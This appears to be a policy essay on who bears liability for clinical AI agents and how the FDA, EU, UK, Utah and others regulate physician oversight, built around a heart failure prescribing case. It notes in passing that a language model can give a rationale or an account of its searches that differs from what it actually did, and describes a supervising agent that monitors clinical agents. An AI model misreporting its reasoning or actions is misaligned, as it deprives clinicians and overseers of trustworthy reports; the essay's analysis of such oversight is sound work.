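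A cardiologist could copy this by writing down a provisional treatment before opening the agent's plan. This would probably look better in court, although most jurors sided against the radiologist even with two readings. It could also reduce the tendency to defer to an answer seen first, but it would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

These experiments predict real verdicts only roughly. Participants in the chemotherapy experiments were told that the treatment had caused the harm and heard no opposing expert witnesses. A judge can also end a case before it reaches a jury if the physician clearly followed the standard of care, even if jurors would have preferred the AI's advice. None of the experiments involved a plan based on incomplete records or an action that no physician had approved, so they are little help in predicting how jurors would treat a clinic that delegated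 such an action.

### The AMA's liability framework

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published an issue brief on liability for clinical AI. As Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the brief gives physicians, developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy the tools distinct responsibilities for preventing harm to patients. Companies build these tools and hospitals install them largely outside physicians' control, so in the AMA's view patients' safety shouldn't depend on physicians alone. Elish makes a similar complaint with the concept of the moral crumple zone.

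In the heart failure case, such a division might make the developer responsible for an agent that continues without outside records, the clinic for installing it without fixing that gap, and the cardiologist for failing to ask an obvious question. Courts can already divide fault this way, but contracts may undo the division afterwards. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework therefore also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. The KevinMD essay warns companies that clinicians stop trusting them when their terms put all the risk of the model's mistakes on the clinician's licence.

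Two weeks later, the AMA called for new federal and state laws. As Bettelheim describes the policy, these would:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended;
- make hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product;
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

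The physician's liability depends heavily on what "as intended" means. If the developer's instructions require the physician to confirm the patient's drug reactions before approving a plan, the cardiologist who signed after twenty seconds did not use the agent as intended. If they require only a physician's approval, the same cardiologist might be protected. That protection would remove one reason to check carefully, and the woman would have to recover her damages from the developer or the clinic.

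The AMA makes a good case for protecting physicians from liability when they could not have known about the error. Its example is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which a physician may be unable to verify. That protection is harder to defend when the physician could have found the error by asking the patient.

### Medical boards, Utah and insurance

The Federation of State Medical Boards places more of the responsibility on physicians. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, complained to Law360 that its principles would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools, whereas the AMA wants shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly, and he pointed to developers as well.

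Ehrenfeld's description may be too strong. The federation's phrase "ultimately responsible" does not rule out claims against anyone else, and its member boards decide who may practise medicine but do not award damages. A board could discipline the cardiologist for a careless approval while a court ordered the developer to pay most of the compensation.

Utah has moved in the opposite direction for its prescribing pilots, by shielding Doctronic's named prescriber from discipline and barring Nolla from disclaiming liability.

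Holding an AI company liable does little for a patient if the company can't pay. Doctors usually carry malpractice insurance, which pays for their legal defence and for damages up to a limit. A young AI company might go bankrupt after one large award, which is a good reason to make insurance compulsory, as the AMA proposes. A useful policy would have to cover decisions that no physician saw, since a policy written for a doctor's negligence might not.

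Liability could cost a lot compared with the price of the service. If one AI prescription in 100,000 led to a $1 million award, the company would need $10 per prescription to cover it, about twice what Nolla charges for a month. Insurers would also have to guess this rate, because they have hardly any past claims to go on. One software fault could injure patients at many clinics at once, so claims might arrive together.

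### Would moving liability change leaders' minds?

Liability worries physicians, and the AMA described it in 2025 as a continuing top issue for them. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians feared legal trouble if they disagreed with an AI recommendation, and one psychiatrist expected to be blamed for trusting a machine if a patient died by suicide. Fear of being sued may not be why clinical leaders insist on prior approval, however.

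The AMA's policies suggest that fear of lawsuits is not the only reason leaders oppose delegating action to AI agents, and that they would still object if someone else agreed to pay. The AMA has wanted developers to be held responsible for system failures for years, as MedTech Dive reported when the association adopted an earlier set of AI policies, yet it still demanded physician direction in June 2026. In its comments on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA listed liability alongside safety, performance, bias and privacy as conditions for trust. Its October framework for agents also requires evidence before an agent gains clinical authority, which a developer's insurance policy would not provide.

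Utah had already promised not to discipline the named prescriber when 11 members of its medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, mainly because they thought each renewal needed a fresh clinical decision. That objection would have been the same if Doctronic had accepted unlimited liability. The case is only rough evidence of how liability affects physicians' objections, because the board members were not the prescribers at risk and the promise did not cover private lawsuits.

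Ehrenfeld told TechNation that it was "too early to tell" whether unsettled policy was holding physicians back from adopting AI. Researchers could test this using the design of the mock-juror studies. They would describe an action delegated to an AI, such as ordering a repeat potassium test or starting a heart drug, to several hundred clinical leaders and ask whether they would allow it, randomly varying whether the developer, the hospital or the physician would be liable. If liability changed the leaders' answers for the blood test but not for the drug, reasons other than liability would matter more to them where the stakes are higher.

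That seems the most likely result. A physician has little need to know the woman personally for a potassium test, so the main remaining concern may well be who pays for a mistake. Before a first dose of sacubitril/valsartan, a leader would still want someone to ask her about past reactions, because compensation would not undo an injury.

Moving liability away from physicians could make some other decision-makers more cautious. Under the AMA's proposal, a hospital that required its doctors to use an agent would be responsible for the agent's harmful errors, so the executives who decide whether to delegate would have more to lose. Developers might respond by limiting their agents to safer tasks or by requiring a physician's approval themselves. If that approval no longer protected developers in court, they would have a financial reason to find out whether it prevents more errors than it causes.

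## What regulators require

In the United States, a physician's ability to check an agent's advice can determine whether the FDA regulates the software as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from device law, provided that clinicians can examine the basis for its advice and don't rely mainly on that advice. Software outside the exemption is a device, and the maker of a riskier device needs the FDA's permission to sell it.

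Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules before agents could prepare orders, so applying them to an agent takes some guesswork.

### Four criteria for exempt software

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, and software must meet four criteria to qualify. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets them. The FDA published this final guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Guidance is not legally binding, but companies use it to predict what the FDA will do. The consultancy Innolitics transcribes the text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The table paraphrases the criteria and applies them to the woman with heart failure.

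| Criterion | To be exempt, the software must | In the heart failure case |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from tests or sensors, or patterns in those signals | The agent may read the written report of a heart scan but may not measure the heart from the scan. |
| Medical information | display, analyse or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | The agent may use her diagnoses, drug list and laboratory results. |
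| Recommendations | support a health professional or give them recommendations | The agent may advise her cardiologist but not the woman herself. |
| Independent review | let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't primarily rely on them | The agent has to show the cardiologist what its advice rests on. |

The data source criterion is hard to apply to repeated measurements. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, and a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, but the FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Its examples give some guidance. Software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings fails the criterion, while software that analyses a heart failure patient's daily readings passes it but fails others. Software that analyses readings from the man who measures his blood pressure at home twice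 a day would probably pass this criterion, but a developer couldn't be certain.

### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA allows exempt software to give a doctor a list of treatments, even one in order of priority. Software that gives a specific treatment output or directive fails the recommendations criterion. In its 2022 guidance, the agency said explicitly that software offering a single selected solution was a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the new version of the guidance omits this statement, and calls the change "a bit confusing" because the rule against specific outputs remains.

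The FDA has instead added a policy of enforcement discretion. It doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. National Law Review points out that the FDA still officially considers such software a device. The agency could therefore reverse the policy without a new law, even if companies rely on it. The change followed complaints about the 2022 guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute.

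*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), by two FDA officials, gives the agency's example of software that writes a recommended plan, including possible drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment. The software takes account of the patient's other diseases, age, sex and preferences, and a clinician should review, revise and finalise the plan. The FDA would exercise discretion over this software, but would regulate it if it also analysed brain scans.

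The FDA doesn't explain how to establish that only one option is appropriate. Another of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, although two or three would work for many infections. For most patients with this woman's type of heart failure, a cardiologist could reasonably choose sacubitril/valsartan, an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, so an agent that named only sacubitril/valsartan would seem to fall outside the policy. Her history of angioedema rules out the first two. The number of appropriate options therefore depends on facts that the agent may not have found, but the developer has to settle the product's legal status before it is used with any patient.

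### What it means to "independently review" advice

The independent review criterion is the closest thing in American device law to a standard for physician oversight. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing the information the software needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also give the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and identify anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

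The FDA illustrates this with software that lists treatments for advanced kidney disease. The software shows which guidelines its advice is based on, how the patient's details match their criteria, and whether the record lacks any expected information. In another example, software that ranks treatments for depression doesn't meet the requirement because the doctor can't open the full reports of the underlying studies or see which best match the patient.

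These standards are fairly hard for a language model to meet. A developer can describe its tests in plain language, but the FDA also thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic was applied to the individual patient. A language model can write a convincing rationale that differs from how it actually produced the recommendation. It would be easier to show how MedDEx reached a recommendation, because it applies guideline rules with deterministic software.

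Following the recommendation about missing data might have saved the woman with heart failure, depending on what counts as "expected" information. If the developer lists only the clinic's own records as the required input, nothing is missing, but if it lists all past drug reactions, the agent should warn the cardiologist that it hasn't searched other hospitals' records. The FDA says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", which supports the broader list, but it doesn't say how widely an agent has to search.

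A more basic limitation is that the criterion concerns whether clinicians can review the software's advice, not whether they do. Exempt software doesn't become a device because a cardiologist signs its plan after twenty seconds. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to check that clinicians can review the advice, but a hospital shouldn't treat exempt status as evidence that its own doctors review it.

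### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA warns that automation bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The agency reasons that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has no time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the independent review criterion.

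Until 2026, the agency also counted urgency against software under the recommendations criterion. Faruq and Deoras explain that it has dropped that interpretation but still considers urgency and the level of automation when it assesses independent review.

The guidance sets no cut-off in hours or days for when a prediction is too urgent for the exemption. Predicting a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is too urgent, while estimating the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant is not. A developer whose software predicts events two weeks ahead has to guess whether its predictions are too urgent. For heart failure, software that lists treatments by disease stage can be exempt, but software that predicts a hospital admission from daily readings is a device, partly because the FDA considers the decision it supports time-critical.

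The FDA's approach accounts for urgent cases better than for clinicians who are short of time. Starting a heart failure drug is not urgent in the FDA's sense, so an agent that recommends one could qualify for the exemption. In the agency's examples of exempt software, the developer expects the clinician to have enough time to understand the basis for the advice. A clinic that allots one minute per plan does not give clinicians that time, and the developer may not know.

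### Three versions of the heart failure agent

The same agent could have a different legal status depending on what its developer lets it do.

| Version | Likely status | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatment options (level A1) | Exempt, if the cardiologist can review the basis for each option | Whether the agent must report records it did not search |
| Prepares orders for approval (level A2) | Probably a device, with enforcement discretion in some cases | Whether a finished order is still a recommendation, and when only one option is appropriate |
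| Adjusts doses itself (level A3 or A4) | A device | What evidence the FDA would want for an agent that chooses among several drugs |

Lists of options are the easiest to classify, because the FDA names software of this kind for heart failure among its exempt examples.

The version that prepares orders is the hardest to classify. The FDA exempts sets of standard orders from which a clinician chooses, but a completed prescription for sacubitril/valsartan at 24/26 mg leaves nothing to choose, so it looks like a specific treatment output. But the cognitive impairment example shows that the agency may tolerate a whole plan if a clinician finalises it. None of the examples deals with software whose recommendation takes effect with one click. A developer might try to stay within the exemption by preparing three alternative orders, one for each suitable class of drug. For this woman, two of the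 three would be dangerous, and the cardiologist would still know no more about her history.

An agent that changes doses without a clinician can't meet the last two criteria, because no clinician can review its output first. The FDA has allowed narrow products of this type. In September 2026, it cleared an app that adjusts insulin doses directly with people who inject insulin for type 2 diabetes (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*). UpDoc's insulin app, cleared in December 2025, lets patients report their glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, according to the FDA's decision summary.

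UpDoc calls its app the first FDA-cleared software with patient-facing language models. Yet a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but no generative AI device. Both statements may be true. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm calculates UpDoc's doses under a plan that the patient's doctor defines, and the language model only handles the conversation. The clearance is a useful precedent for the blood pressure agent, which would choose between two doses under a clinic's rules, but a much weaker one for an agent that uses a language model to pick the next heart drug.

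When a product combines exempt and regulated functions, the FDA focuses on the regulated ones. An agent's record summaries could therefore fall outside device law while its dosing function went through review. Liu and Liu similarly classify each task separately.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) invited comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy, and the agency left open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

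The FDA's discussion paper ranks software by what it does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information that doesn't direct a decision, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Telling someone how to change their insulin ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the ranking.

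This scheme suits the heart failure agent better than the exemption's criteria do. The agent would order the patient's repeat potassium test autonomously, but a mistake would have limited consequences. A mistake in preparing her first dose of sacubitril/valsartan would have severe consequences, but the agent would do that under supervision. So far, though, the scheme is of limited use to developers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't said which functions count as devices, or what evidence each combination of activity and harm would require.

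The FDA is considering testing these products somewhat as doctors are tested. A developer would first test the finished product on standard cases, then confirm its performance under more realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. Agents would face an extra test of whether they plan safely, detect tool errors, and stop for a human before an irreversible action. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that products might be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The panel would usually be the tougher standard, since its members can correct one another.

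The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to developers, supports this trade because a study before release tests only one version of the software. However, the first patients would bear the extra uncertainty. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

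On agents, the discussion paper mostly contains questions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency wants to know whether multi-step action, the use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for additional oversight. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In early November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) still described the agency's approach as an open question.

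Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could still take months or years. Key guidance came years after a 2019 discussion paper on AI. Meanwhile, the FDA's TEMPO pilot lets some companies collect real-world data without the usual authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

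### ADVOCATE and its supervising agent

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research for the US government, is paying for an attempt to win FDA authorisation for a clinical agent. Its ADVOCATE programme aims to build an agent that looks after people with heart failure between visits, provides some care autonomously and calls in the clinical team when needed. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme. It justifies the programme partly by the shortage of specialists, since nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

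Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are developing competing agents. UpDoc is keeping the conversation separate from clinical authority, as it does in its insulin app. A system of rules written by clinicians will check every action its agent proposes against approved protocols before the agent carries it out.

Stanford University is building an agent to supervise the clinical agents after release, looking for unsafe recommendations or unfamiliar situations. Cases pass through up to three stages, each using more computing power than the last: an outlier filter, a rule-based screen, and an auditing agent that investigates in depth and gives reasons a person can inspect. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs ADVOCATE, considers the supervising agent the harder part.

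A supervisor of this kind could read every plan, which no physician has time to do. But the plan for sacubitril/valsartan would be a difficult test. It looks ordinary, so the outlier filter might pass it, and the rule check would find "no known drug allergies" in the record. Only the auditing agent would be likely to ask about other hospitals, but the case might not reach it.

The developers must submit an application to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts. ARPA-H had planned to choose the teams in June 2026, so applications would be due around mid-2028, and the FDA would decide later. EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI*, which summarises the original call for proposals, describes two years of development and testing followed by 15 months of large studies in health systems. ARPA-H may drop some teams during the programme.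 Kaiser Permanente plans shadow deployments and randomised trials, and Duke University will run tests at five health systems and at rural sites. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. These studies could supply much of the missing evidence on whether agents can manage a chronic disease over months.

### Federal control of devices, state control of medicine

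An FDA authorisation would not by itself let an ADVOCATE agent prescribe. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device for a particular purpose, but states license doctors, nurses and pharmacists and decide who may practise medicine. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" for certain drugs, and largely leaves it to the states to decide who qualifies.

The division works well for a scalpel or a scanner, because a licensed person uses the product. An agent that renews prescriptions is a product that, in effect, also does the job of its licensed user. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and fear confusion between regulators.

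Utah's waivers for its pilots don't cover federal device law. Under the FDA's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals is a device. Nolla's acne service raises a further issue because it uses photographs of the patient's face, and the FDA treats even an ordinary photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

The FDA may not intervene, since it chooses not to enforce the rules for some software it considers low-risk. If it does, it could halt a pilot that Utah regards as lawful. If it doesn't, other states may conclude that they can authorise AI prescribers without the FDA. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would partly settle the matter by letting AI count as a prescriber only if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

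Some states have moved in the opposite direction from Utah. A 2025 Illinois law, which covers only mental health care, bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved. Under a Texas law from the same year, practitioners who use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record must review the records the AI creates and tell patients about its use. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act applies to insurers and allows only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

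None of the three laws would clearly cover the heart failure plan in every state where a clinic might use it. In most places, older licensing and pharmacy laws require a doctor to authorise the prescription.

### Human oversight in the European Union

European device law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs the treatment of an individual patient is generally a device, and its class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Most such software is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. A mistaken first dose of sacubitril/valsartan could kill, so the heart failure agent could belong in class IIb or even class III, the highest. The agent would still be regulated if it listed three options instead of one.

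The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, including medical devices that need this independent assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

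Article 14 doesn't require a physician to approve every output. A hospital could plausibly argue that retrospective review and a reliable way to stop the agent are enough for repeat potassium tests, but this would be much harder to argue for the first dose of a dangerous drug. The article is also more explicit than the FDA's criteria about the person overseeing the agent, although a hospital could train its cardiologists well and still give them only a minute to review each plan.

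The AI Act's original text applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed that most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already covers new products, whether or not Article 14 ends up applying to them.

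Data protection law comes closer to requiring a real review. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the limits are tighter when the decisions use health data. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. A clinic whose doctors approve every plan might therefore struggle to show that a human took part in the decision.

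### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute like the EU's. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under device regulations from 2002, and has run a test programme called the AI Airlock to find out where those regulations don't suit AI. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

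British law on medicines restricts prescribing to listed professions, such as doctors and suitably qualified nurses and pharmacists. An agent can draft a prescription, but a member of one of these professions has to issue it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses "meaningful human involvement" as a test for automated decisions about people, so a British clinic could face the same difficulty as a European one if its doctors approve the agent's plans without reviewing them.

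The World Health Organization (WHO) can only advise governments. In its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, it said that people should remain in control of medical decisions. It also recommended human supervision at points during both development and use, so that oversight doesn't fall only to the doctor at the end. In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other data, the WHO warned of automation bias and of clinicians losing skills as they rely on such systems.

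### Common requirements and conflicts

A developer that wanted to sell the heart failure agent in all these places would find some agreement:

- The developer should tell users what the agent is for, what information it needs and where it may fail.
- A clinician who receives the agent's advice must be free to reject it.
- Greater possible harm calls for stricter control.
- Automation bias is a known hazard, and the FDA, the EU and the WHO all mention it by name.

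Regulators disagree about when a person has to act. In Illinois, a therapist must approve a treatment plan before it is used. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene, which could happen after a low-risk action is taken. Utah's agreements allow some decisions to take effect before any physician sees them.

Regulators also disagree on how much a doctor's involvement should reduce other safeguards. In the United States, software that only advises a doctor may avoid FDA review. In the EU, the same software usually needs an independent assessment because a doctor might follow bad advice. The European approach fits the evidence better, since physicians miss many of the mistakes they are supposed to catch. But it is slower and more expensive, which could keep a useful agent away from patients who have no cardiologist.

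The rules also differ over what makes a review genuine. For the FDA, it depends on the information on the screen; under the AI Act, on the overseer's training and authority; and under data protection law, on whether the reviewer could really change the outcome. A clinic could satisfy all three and still miss the woman's angioedema, because none of them specifies which hospitals' records an agent has to search.

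## Oversight designs that could satisfy regulators and clinicians

A clinic can set its own list of records that an agent must search before drafting a plan. It can also change what physicians see when they approve plans and how much time they have. For actions it delegates to the agent, the clinic needs other controls, such as fixed limits and a quick way to stop the agent.

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* calls for minimum conditions for meaningful human control, which existing rules mostly lack. Utah has started to write some. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state's AI office posted on 24 November. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician judges each output against that patient's own case before the patient receives it, and has the power to change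 or reject it. Five practices don't count:

- spot checks that cover only some of the outputs;
- checks made once the patient already has the output;
- confirmation that the software ran or that the paperwork is in order, and nothing more;
- automatic release of any output that no clinician blocks;
- review by a clinician whose queue is too long, or who lacks the time or information to judge each output.

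The last item would rule out a cardiologist who has one minute per plan or can't tell which records the agent searched. The office calls the draft "not set in stone", but the list is a useful test for any design that relies on prior approval.

### Source links and a list of missing records

An agent can link each recommendation to the guideline passage or chart entry behind it. A physician can then check a surprising dose against its source in seconds, so the links help most in catching invented facts and misread documents.

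In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, citations also helped physicians judge when to trust the AI. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer, but on only 65.8% of the others. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct answer in 76.9% of cases when they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% when they didn't.

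However, the same experiment found that physicians resist a wrong answer much less when a citation seems to support it. Developers could use separate software to check that each cited passage supports the recommendation. This check would not have helped with the heart failure plan, because its citations were accurate.

A list of missing records deals with omission errors more directly. Ordinary software compares the agent's search log with the sources the clinic expects it to search, and marks each source as "records found", "no records found" or "not searched". It should use the log because a language model's own account of its searches could be wrong. Next to "no known drug allergies", the cardiologist would see that the entry comes from one clinic and that the agent has not searched any other hospital's records. The software can check only for sources the clinic expects, so someone also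 has to ask the patient where else she has been treated.

The list of missing data is easy to produce and follows the FDA's recommendation to identify such gaps, but there is little evidence on how physicians would respond to it. If the same warning appeared on all 300 plans in a week, they would probably stop reading it. A clinic could reduce this problem by holding an order only when the missing information could make the drug being ordered dangerous.

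### The physician's own view first

A physician who writes down a provisional treatment before opening the agent's plan has something to compare it with. One line may be enough, such as "start an ACE inhibitor, ask about past reactions". Writing it first may reduce automation bias and, as the mock-juror results suggested, legal risk.

Whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first may matter less than one might expect. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and Chen) tested both orders with 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources. In both orders, the AI also wrote a synthesis of the two opinions, and this synthesis may have mattered more than the order.

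The physician's opinion can also sway the AI's output. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later analysis of 58 cases from this trial. When the AI answered second, its output fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, versus 3% when it answered first. The researchers had told it to reason independently. A clinic that wants two separate opinions should therefore have the agent finish its plan before it can read the physician's.

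Other AI models can provide a further opinion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but because it saw both cues, it is unclear which one helped. Three models reading the same incomplete record might also all rate the heart failure plan highly, and the resulting green light would make the physician less likely to question it.

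The format of the AI's reasoning also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is awkward for developers, because the FDA is more lenient towards software that lists options than towards software that recommends one. However, a list of treatments may not have the same effect as a list of diagnoses.

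### Planted errors and protected time

A clinic can check whether its physicians are paying attention by adding test plans with known errors to the queue. Physicians know that some plans are tests, but not which ones. If the clinic also adds test plans that independent experts consider sound, it can estimate both how many errors physicians correct ($d$ in the earlier model) and how many good plans they make worse ($h$).

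Measuring $d$ well takes many test plans. If a physician catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of $d$ is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If a clinic pooled 100 tests across its physicians and got the same 60%, the range would narrow to about 50–70%.

Some of the test plans should contain errors of omission, such as prescribing a drug that a record the agent didn't search would rule out. Because the test patients are invented and can't be called, a physician who asks to call one should get credit for catching the error. The clinic must also make sure that no test order reaches a real pharmacy.

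Planting errors in some treatment plans may help keep physicians alert, though this needs testing in clinics. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations in a row without incident will check the next one less carefully. It advises hospitals to track how often physicians override the agent, because a rate near zero may mean they are approving plans without checking them properly. But a high rate doesn't prove that they review plans carefully, since physicians can also reject good plans.

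None of this helps a physician who has no time. Limiting the number of plans per hour is probably better than disabling the approval button for the first two minutes, because a physician could look at something else until the button worked. If an hour of a cardiologist's time costs $200 (an invented figure), reviewing 12 plans an hour costs about $17 per plan. A clinic that won't pay this for a low-risk plan should consider delegating the action openly instead of asking for a signature that means little.

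### When the clinician writes the plan and AI checks it

In the reverse arrangement, the clinician writes the plan and the AI checks it for mistakes. The clinician has to think about the patient first and has no finished plan to defer to.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tested this on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the record each time the clinician finishes part of it. A green tick means the tool found no concern, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert marks a possible safety problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing,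 but the clinician still makes the decision.

The team compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is one fewer visit with a treatment error in about every 14. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red also fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so clinicians may have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

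Much of Penda's work went into timing and thresholds. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and were uncomfortable taking it back. Red alerts for missing medical history appeared too often, so Penda relaxed the threshold. That made the tool easier to use, but missing history is what made the heart failure plan dangerous. A list of missing records would face the same trade-off.

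A later trial was less conclusive. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool, but chance could explain the difference. Expert reviewers did rate treatment plans as better when clinicians had the tool.

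Clinicians often didn't fully follow the AI's advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. An AI that only advises can't prevent an error if the clinician ignores its advice.

The tool may still have helped particular patients. Njeri, a clinical officer, said it helped catch an infant's heart defect that "I would have missed on any other day" (Michigan Public, 2026). Such cases can be too rare to change the average. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

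AI Consult cost about $0.04 per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it. The reverse arrangement therefore adds little cost or time to ordinary care, but it gives up most of the time an agent could save, because the clinician still writes every plan. The results may not apply well to chronic heart disease, since most of the trial's patients had infections and only 1.5% were over 55.

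### Limits on what an agent may do alone

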